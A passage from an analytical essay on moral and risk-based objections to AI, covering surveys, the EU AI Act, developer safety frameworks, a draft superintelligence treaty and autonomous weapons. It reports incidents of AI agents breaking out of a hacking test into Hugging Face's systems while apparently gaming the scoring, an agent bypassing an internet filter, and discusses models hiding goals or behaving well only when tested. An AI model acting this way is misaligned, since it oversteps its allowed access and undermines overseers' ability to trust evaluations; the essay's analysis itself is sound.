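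The occupations at the top are not all there for the same reason. Motorcycles are already faster than every sprinter, but nobody thinks they should replace sprinters, because people watch a race to see what a human body can do. People can therefore reject machine athletes without objecting to them morally. Judges are different because people do want correct rulings, but they may also want a person to be accountable for those rulings.

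For about another 30% of occupations, respondents neither supported automation nor found it repugnant. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a reposted Harvard article, gives bakers and nuclear reactor operators as examples of jobs where better technology did not win people's support. It also reports that about 94% of respondents favoured AI as an aid to human workers. Much of the resistance is therefore to replacing people, and a rule that kept a person in the job could address it.

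The two surveys are compatible because Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues describe opponents, while Friis and Riley describe occupations. Most resistance to using AI in an occupation can depend on how well it performs, even if most committed opponents don't care about performance. Suppose that, of 100 people considering AI for some job, 40 support it, 35 are unsure and 25 are opposed, including 15 who would never accept it. If the AI improves enough to win over everyone else, support rises from 40 to 85, so a majority now favors automating the job, although 15 of the 25 original opponents still object.

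Both surveys ask people to suppose something they may not believe. Royzman and his colleagues raised this problem about GM food, and it is probably worse for AI. A tomato is safe if it doesn't harm the people who eat it or the fields around it. A safe and beneficial AI therapist would also have to keep secrets, notice when a patient is lying, and not leave the patient dependent on the company that sells it. A respondent who says "never" may be unable to imagine such a therapist. Surveys may also understate opposition. Riley said in the Harvard article that people find it easy to accept automation in a survey but may be less comfortable once it starts to happen.

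### Dishonest and unnatural uses

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether risk and benefit are enough to explain which uses and treatments of AI people accept. In the study, 589 American adults each judged 12 items from a list of 100. They ticked whether each item was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

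Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6% of the variation in average acceptability, and adding the other three qualities raised this to 91.4%. The model explains much less of the disagreement between individuals. People may also tick "dishonest" because they already dislike something. When the researchers corrected for this by averaging the perceptions of supporters and opponents, the five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation.

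The effect sizes suggest that people usually weigh unnaturalness against benefits rather than treating it as decisive, at least in private life. For personal uses, predicted acceptability would rise by 2.7 points if everybody rather than nobody saw a benefit, and fall by 1.6 if everybody rather than nobody saw the use as unnatural. A large enough benefit could therefore outweigh the objection. For uses by organisations, the figures were about 1.1 and 2.6, so an employer or a court would find it much harder to win people over by pointing to benefits. These are averages, so there could also be a minority for whom no benefit is enough.

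People with more experience of a particular use of AI generally found it more acceptable, even when an organisation had chosen it for them. Familiarity may weaken the objections, as it seems to have done with IVF. But people also try what they already approve of, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

People who oppose one use of AI on principle don't necessarily oppose related uses. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They measured principled opposition with statements, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They then asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

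Agreement with the principle was unrelated to support for the six uses overall, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system, the least popular use in every country. Even for that system, belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strongly associated with people's answers as agreement with the principle was. People who hold the principle seem to apply it fairly precisely to machines that kill on their own, and many of them accept the satellite analysis. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral objections to AI are all one sentiment, although the two studies measured different things. Jungherr and his colleagues asked about a specific principle, and the general attitude they measured, belief in AI's benefits, did carry over from one use to the next.

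These surveys cannot show whether an absolute objection is a good one. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) addresses this question in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* and grants that such an objection could be reasonable. Whether it is depends on the arguments for it, which differ considerably in how much they rely on facts.

### Care and judgement

Critics of AI caregiving say that people who are helpless, grieving or dying are owed someone's concern, and that a machine producing kind words has none. An AI system can remind an old man to take his pills and talk to him patiently at three in the morning, but on this view, leaving him entirely to machines wrongs him even if he is healthy and content.

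Trials could show whether a machine makes a patient lonelier, whether his children visit less, and whether nurses use the time they save to sit with patients. These findings matter a great deal in practice, because the alternative to a machine may be nobody. But no trial could show whether the patient is owed another person's concern, so the findings would not change the mind of someone who objects to the machine because they believe he is.

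The argument that a machine feels no concern for a patient is a better reason to pay for more nurses than to ban the machine. A tired, distracted nurse may feel no concern either, and nobody forbids her to work. A defender can reply that she is at least able to feel it, and that the patient can appeal to her. That seems right, and it supports a rule that some person must remain responsible for the patient. It doesn't show that a machine should be forbidden to help him out of bed, and he might even prefer the machine to a stranger.

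People also object to AI making moral decisions. In one experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants were asked about using AI either to check whether people follow moral rules or to make moral decisions itself. Those asked about checking were more willing to use it. Among those asked about decisions, 52% mentioned that moral situations are too emotional, subjective or complex for a machine, compared with 33% of those asked about checking. The objection about complexity concerns performance, so a better system might overcome it. Some participants also saw an advantage in a machine that has no selfish motives. Neither point answers the objection that a person who loses her liberty is entitled to a decision by someone who understands what losing it means.

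### Art and the use of other people's work

A listener moved by a song about a dead child is moved partly by the thought that somebody felt this and wanted to tell her. She may feel cheated if a program generated the song from a one-line request, even though every note is the same. A forged Vermeer is still a forgery even if it fools every expert, so experiments in which people cannot tell AI pictures from human ones don't address her objection, and better imitation makes the problem worse.

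Her objection has factual limits, however. Some artists use AI as a tool and work on a piece for weeks, so whether anyone meant anything by a piece depends on how it was made. Human songwriters also write about griefs they never had. Her complaint is mostly about being misled, and a label would solve that. Someone who still objects to a clearly labelled AI song that other people enjoy needs a further reason, perhaps that a culture loses something when its songs no longer come from anyone's life. This is partly a prediction, but it would take decades to test, and people would disagree about what counts as a loss.

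Artists often object more strongly to how companies obtained the training data. Developers trained models on huge numbers of books, pictures and recordings, often without asking the people who made them. An illustrator may think this wrong even if she has lost no commissions, just as she would object to a stranger borrowing her car while she slept. Defenders answer that human artists also learn from other people's work without asking permission. She can reply that no student copies millions of pictures, and that she shared her work on the understanding that only people would learn from it.

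The principle that others should not take an artist's work without her consent is moral, but nearly everything else in the argument can be tested against evidence. Records can show whether a company used her pictures, whether she agreed, and whether the model can reproduce them. Unlike a taboo on AI art, the objection also comes with a clear condition for dropping it, which is that the model be trained only on licensed work. A few artists would refuse a licence at any price, but a developer can leave their work out.

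The same argument applies to personal data. DT Next's *Pope Leo XIV's defense of humanity* quotes the Pope's complaint that companies gain control of the health data of whole peoples, "often collected under the pretext of aid, research or innovation". If the pretext is false, the people never agreed to the real use, and good medicines developed from their data would not change that.

### Companions that claim to have feelings

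A companion app might tell a lonely widower that it missed him while he was away. If nothing in the program can miss anybody, the statement is false, and the company that designed it to talk this way profits when he believes it. He can forget in the moment that he is talking to software, even if he knows it in general. The usual defence compares him to a reader who knows that the characters in a novel don't exist, but a novel doesn't address its reader by name every evening.

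Several parts of this dispute are factual. Researchers can ask users what they believe about the app and track whether they become more or less isolated. If users fully understood what they were talking to, the charge of deception would largely fail. A designer could also remove the false statements and see whether anyone still wanted the product.

Some people would object even then. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, 97% of those who judged a romantic relationship with an AI robot called it unnatural, the highest figure for any of the 100 items. Midgley recommended spelling out the objection behind such a reaction. One possible objection is that love involves being answerable to someone whose needs may conflict with one's own, and that having a companion with no needs leads the user to expect love without this. That is partly a claim about character, which studies of long-term users could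 support or weaken. But no such study could test the view that one-sided love is degrading even when it changes nothing else about the user.

### Beings that might suffer

All these arguments assume that AI feels nothing, but another objection is that future systems might have feelings. If a program could suffer, a company might create a million suffering copies of it in an afternoon, possibly without anyone noticing. In 2021, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

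This is a risk-based restriction by the test of the lifting condition, although the predicted victims are machines, because proof that a certain kind of system cannot feel would remove the reason for restricting it. Such proof is hard to get because scientists disagree about what consciousness is, and a system trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. As with mirror bacteria, the most direct way to learn more might be to build the systems people are afraid to build.

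Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among researchers. For 2100, the medians were 60% and 70%. Both groups thought it only slightly more likely than not that people would be able to tell whether an AI system had subjective experience.

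Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreed, while 31% supported a government ban and 41% opposed one. Opposition to a ban was higher among researchers, at 66%. An earlier survey about sentient AI found majority support for a ban, so the answer may depend on the wording or on who is asked.

Concern for the machines is probably not the main reason for the caution. In the same survey, 59% of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) found that people rated ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. Eriksson and colleagues found that most people accept shutting down a system that says it is conscious and asks to continue existing (an average of 5.24 out of 7). If many supporters of a ban fear for themselves,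 evidence that conscious machines would be harmless might reduce their support, even though it would not address the machines' welfare.

Someone might also hold that it is wrong to create a conscious being in order to use it, even if the being enjoys the work. Evidence that the being was happy would not answer this objection, which resembles the Council of Europe's objection to treating cloned people as instruments.

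### The Vatican and the human person

The Catholic Church has set out the most developed religious position on AI. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican offices issued *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, because human understanding belongs to a person with a body, relationships and a capacity to seek God. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He presented *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) on 25 May alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

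Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical* quotes the central claim, that a person's dignity "does not depend on the capacities he possesses" but is a gift from God. No test of what AI can do could count against this. If dignity came from intelligence, a machine that outscored people on every exam would threaten it, and so would a more intelligent person. Someone who doesn't believe in God can accept much of this conclusion, since most people already think that a newborn and a professor matter equally. But the principle alone doesn't determine which uses of AI offend against dignity.

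Pope Leo has not proposed a taboo on AI. The Church rejects IVF as an act, whatever good comes of it, but Leo writes that the first choice is not whether to say yes or no to technology. He asks for independent audits, transparent algorithms and ways to appeal decisions. OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'* quotes him calling a slower pace of adoption sometimes "an exercise of responsible care for the human family", which allows for faster adoption when people know more. He also condemns the low pay of workers who label data and remove disturbing material. Employers could address that objection by paying and treating these workers better.

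Pope Leo is stricter elsewhere, writing that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (Cakirtekin, 2026, *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence*). He more plausibly means that machines should not rule people or matter more than people than that machines should never exceed human ability. Machines surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, and on his own account this took nothing from anyone's dignity. The limit he sets is moral, so a machine's competence as a ruler would not justify crossing it.

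He is equally firm that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. He argues this partly by predicting that AI will make conflicts faster and lower the threshold for violence, which military historians may one day be able to check. He also says that AI makes war more impersonal by reducing its victims to data. This objection would apply even to a weapon that never hit a civilian, because it would still reduce the soldiers it killed to data.

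## What current restrictions on AI rest on

Lawmakers have adopted few of these moral objections unchanged. Most AI restrictions that governments and companies have adopted or are discussing rest on predicted harm, although several also appeal to dignity or public consent. Only some specify the conditions under which they would end.

### Bans and duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts uses of AI mainly in two ways. Article 5 has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. A longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, judging loan applications and marking exams, remains legal, but suppliers must assess each system's risks, document the system, test its accuracy and make it possible for a person to oversee it.

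The law includes a condition for lifting the high-risk duties. Article 7 lets the European Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if removing it doesn't lower the overall level of protection. A maker of hiring software could help make the case for removal by showing, over several years and at many employers, that its product treats equally qualified applicants equally. Someone would still have to decide how much unequal treatment counts as a significant risk.

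The bans in the EU AI Act look more like taboos. The Act's preamble condemns the practices as contrary to EU values, including respect for human dignity, and only new legislation can remove a ban. But most of the bans have limits that depend on the system's effects or purpose.

| Practice banned by Article 5 | Limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with techniques they don't notice | Applies only if significant harm results or is likely |
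| Inferring emotions at work or in schools | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Allowed for some purposes, such as finding missing people |
| Collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases | None |

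The EU AI Act's ban on reading workers' emotions rests on both risk and taboo. The preamble expresses doubt that AI can infer emotions reliably, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Better technology could remove that doubt, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks an employer has no right to know that a cashier is sad. That person would object more to an accurate detector than to an inaccurate one.

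In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also extended the bans to cover AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

The prohibitions are easier to obey than the high-risk duties and threaten less business income, which explains this more simply than the idea that moral prohibitions are sturdier than risk rules. A company can obey a ban by not doing something. To obey the high-risk duties, it has to know what counts as adequate testing or record-keeping, and the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that were supposed to define this. The Commission gave this reason when it proposed the delay in November 2025. Compliance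 is also expensive, so many businesses wanted more time, whereas hardly any respectable company earns money from fake nude pictures. As with the European bans on growing GM crops, supporters lose little by keeping the prohibition. Nobody had shown that hiring software is safe, so the delay loosened risk-based rules without any reassuring data.

The two new bans also rest on different reasons. The main objection to a fake nude picture of a real woman is that she didn't agree to it, so her consent would remove the objection. A wholly synthetic picture of child abuse may depict no real child. Opponents of such pictures predict harms, for example that they will encourage offenders or make real victims harder to find, and researchers could test both. But few people would want to legalise the pictures even if studies found neither effect, so this ban is probably the closest thing to a taboo in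 the Act.

### Developers' thresholds and pauses

AI companies also restrict themselves. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a High and a Critical level for hacking. These thresholds are based on risk, and companies can test whether a model has reached one. A model that stays below it can keep lighter rules.

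In 2026, tests mostly gave reasons for stricter restrictions. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February, as a precaution, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. It gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Incidents had the same effect. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and stopped part of its other training for two weeks. In September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then announced that it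 would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its task.

These restrictions change with evidence, as risk-based restrictions should. But OpenAI's condition for lifting them is its own confidence, which is vague, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has met it.

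Anthropic weakened its main commitment although no evidence had shown that the danger was smaller. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The size of that lead affects what the company would lose by pausing, and whether a pause would protect anyone if a rival then built the same thing, but it doesn't affect how dangerous Anthropic's model is.

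In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. If companies agreed on a pace, each would lose less by pausing, and Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge would be weaker.

### The statement on superintelligence

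In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

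The 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting the restriction, as the 2015 statement on heritable genome editing did. In 2015 the organisers wanted scientists to resolve the safety problems, whereas the 2025 signatories want scientists to agree that development will be safe. Agreement is easier to observe than safety, but nobody has specified whose agreement counts or how many dissenters would be too many. The second condition, "public buy-in", seems a lower standard than the "broad societal consensus" of 2015, since a large majority might be enough. The 2015 statement also applied to one proposed application at a time and called for regular review, while the 2025 statement covers the whole technology and has no schedule for review.

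The signatories don't all treat the conditions as achievable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, which makes it purely risk-based. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, no research could satisfy the first condition. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligence "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the statement's introduction, which lists losses of freedom and dignity among the concerns, as well as unemployment and extinction. Because their reasons differ, the signatories may disagree about when to lift the prohibition.

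In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure from a Reuters/Ipsos poll. If these people meant what they said, scientific agreement would remove their objection, so meeting the statement's first condition would do much to meet its second, public buy-in. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who support the present lack of regulation, which would count everyone without an opinion as an opponent.

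### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that could put such a prohibition into effect. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The stated reason for the prohibition is that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but think that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable.

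Since nobody can measure how close a model is to superintelligence, the draft limits the computation used to train it. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Developers could no longer train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility.

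The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms have been reducing the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, five years from now, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that today takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 243 (3⁵) times as much. After a decade, a fixed limit on computation would stop very little unless algorithms also stopped improving.

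The EU's AI Act also uses computation as a stand-in for danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The MIRI draft sets a stricter presumption, which requires the coalition to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

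Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need to have spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The conditions also include a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Political leaders might want to add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. Most of these conditions concern risk, though the last ones would need political agreement as well as evidence.

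However, these conditions appear in the discussion of the treaty, while the article on duration simply makes the treaty unlimited. The parties would hold a review conference every three years. An amendment would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could keep the restrictions in place however good the evidence became. The technical body could adjust the computing limits more easily, after testing the models that developers are still allowed to train. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips.

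### Whether rivals would stop

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often accept that the danger is real but object that no country would stop while its rivals continued. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues examine this objection using a game-theory model in which two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

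In a simplified case of the model, the rival has paused, a state that races is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, and a state that also pauses gains nothing. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is positive when C is below about 5.7. A government will therefore race unless it thinks a catastrophe is nearly six times as bad as victory is good. If the rival is racing, pausing is less attractive, because a system that escapes control in one country would endanger the other too.

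In the full model, a race is most likely when the two states are almost level and the winner gains much more than the loser. When both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. In some intermediate cases, each would prefer a joint pause but fears that the other will cheat, and inspections help. A pause also becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when the two sides are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence.

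The model shows that a moratorium need not conflict with self-interest, but not that one is likely. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that only a limited range of conditions currently favours a pause. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, so it reflects opinion rather than a count of accidents. Two of the seven researchers also belong to the institute that published the statement. Still, the model helps to explain why Anthropic tied its pauses to its lead. When competitors are free to ignore a risk-based restriction, its survival depends on more than evidence about the danger.

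### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone doesn't count if a person still decides whom to attack. Missile defences that shoot down incoming rockets can be autonomous without targeting people.

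Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that killing a person because sensor readings matched a profile violates his dignity, even if the attack is lawful, since nobody considered whether he in particular should die. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, says people must never leave life-and-death decisions to machines, as ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports.

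The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic or take revenge, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold fire until it has clearly identified the target. If Arkin is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. His supporters can add that an artillery shell can't consider its victims either, and that a frightened young soldier firing at a moving shape does little to respect anyone's dignity.

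Armies could test part of Arkin's claim by running trials that compare how often machines and soldiers mistake a farmer for a fighter under the same conditions. It would be harder to test whether a machine can judge proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, because experts disagree about the right answers. An enemy would also try to fool the machine in ways the trials had not included.

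A low error rate might not protect civilians if armies attack more often. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes per attack would kill five times as many people by mistake if the army used it ten times as often. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that in 2026 AI helped American forces select an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time, though people may still have approved those strikes.

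None of these findings would refute the dignity argument, but they do affect the consequences of accepting it. If machines killed far fewer civilians, someone who still wanted a ban would have to justify the additional deaths to the victims' families by arguing that the manner of killing matters more than the number of dead. That position is hard to hold but coherent, since most people would also reject torture that saved a few lives.

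The ICRC's proposal separates risk from taboo fairly well. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Engineers could in principle remove a weapon from the first prohibition by making its behaviour predictable, but a weapon designed to attack people would remain banned however predictable it became.

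Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. One of its protocols banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely. The parties have adopted no new rules on weapons for about 30 years, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report. They decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

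In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The parties to the convention then held talks in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties instead gave themselves two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

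Some governments maintained that the existing laws of war are sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. This is a claim about consequences, so evidence about how the weapons behave in battle could support or undermine it. But the countries with the best evidence are mostly those that build the weapons, and they have military reasons not to share it. Evidence of danger may not help opponents of the weapons much. In the nine-country survey, people who saw more risk in AI were somewhat more supportive of military uses. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them regard such weapons as a strategic necessity.

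### How far AI risk claims can be tested

Testing works best for claims about what a model can do now. Evaluators can give it a computer to break into or a software project to finish, and others can repeat the test. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence, since the testers may not have found the right instructions or the model may have performed below its ability. Even so, outsiders could check a company's claim that its model is dangerous or harmless if the company gave them access.

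Observed misbehaviour is also a matter of fact, but people disagree about what it means. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do serious damage outside the task they were given. The research group METR investigated the attack and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This looks more like cheating in an exam than an attempt to escape human control. It is still worrying, because a more capable system that cheats could do more harm, and because OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated. ABC Color quotes the ICRC citing such behaviour as a reason for urgent rules on weapons, although an AI system breaking out of a test does not show how accurately a drone identifies tanks.

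Predictions about superintelligence are the hardest to test, because nobody has built it and an experiment that confirmed the worst prediction would kill everyone. Mirror bacteria pose a similar problem, but biologists can already describe in some detail how they would evade the immune system. AI researchers have no comparably precise account of how a system would come to have dangerous goals. Scher and colleagues admit that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

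Sceptics therefore call the prediction of catastrophe unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that estimates of extinction risk rest neither on a record of similar events nor on an established theory. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues cite lying and cheating by present models as evidence that alignment is failing, but they also expect much tougher problems to appear only in more advanced systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. If present models behaved perfectly, they could apparently still reply that the real test was to come, which gives the sceptics' objection some support.

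One reply is that evidence can legitimately count for more in one direction than in the other. A student who fails an easy exam will probably fail a hard one, but passing the easy exam doesn't show that she would pass the hard one. Similarly, suppose someone gives loss of control a 10% chance, and thinks a certain test would catch a model deceiving its testers 10% of the time if the danger is real and 1% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, catching one deception would raise their estimate to about 53%, while one clean test would lower it only to 9.2%.

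But if misbehaviour would raise her estimate, a clean test must lower it, and ten independent clean tests would bring it down to about 4%. She might object that a dangerous model would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence of safety, but misbehaviour would also be weaker evidence of danger than she thought, because a dangerous model would misbehave less often in tests.

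Another reply is that a claim can be partly testable even if its final prediction isn't. The prediction of catastrophe depends on several others, including that training often produces goals nobody intended, that models will hide such goals, and that safeguards that work on weaker systems fail on stronger ones. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether their methods detect it. They can also develop a safeguard on a small model and check whether it still works on a larger one. The more often these methods and safeguards work, the less likely loss of control would seem.

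Scher and colleagues do accept evidence of this kind, since their conditions for lifting the treaty include a record of solving alignment problems, so their claim is not strictly unfalsifiable. But they don't specify which problems researchers would have to solve, or how well a method must work on today's systems before anyone should trust it on a superintelligence. Two people could therefore agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether researchers had met the condition.

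## Whether to argue for AI restrictions as risk claims or as moral boundaries

People who want to restrict advanced AI disagree about how to make the case. They can offer evidence that a system is likely to cause harm, or they can say that nobody has the right to build it. The choice affects who joins them and what their supporters will do if the danger turns out to be small.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement that makes a mild version of the risk argument. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. MIRI also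 argues from risk, but in support of a much stricter measure, its draft treaty against superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that accepting a 10% chance of extinction "is wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks", such as those of nuclear power. ControlAI, a London campaign group, warns legislators directly about extinction.

PauseAI, an international protest movement, adds a moral accusation. da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe some companies and governments as ready to "gamble everyone's lives for a shot at winning the race". Stop AI, an American group whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. It gives extinction as a reason, but because the ban would be permanent, no safety research could end it.

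### What risk claims can achieve

People can test many claims about risk even if they distrust whoever made them. A campaigner whose claim fails can admit the mistake without giving up a principle, which gives people more reason to believe her next warning. Restrictions based on risk claims also have a way to end, as those on recombinant DNA did after the organisers of the Asilomar conference limited its agenda to safety.

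People who otherwise disagree can sometimes agree on a modest risk claim. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, credits the employees' success partly to their asking for preparation rather than a slowdown and not spelling out the full threat to human existence. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend policies that would have little downside if the risks "prove overblown", so an official could adopt them while still doubting the danger.

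The companies responded warmly. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Other powerful people have been harder to persuade. The White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" in October 2025 after one of its executives warned about AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

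Officials who are persuaded may still do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told a PauseAI conference that she agreed with the group but needed more public support. Many voters already believe the warning but don't treat it as a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

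### Waiting for something to go wrong

Each new model released without a disaster makes earlier warnings look foolish, even if they were reasonable. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full version that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since. PauseAI (2024) proposed to stop the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and companies have since trained many such systems without causing a catastrophe.

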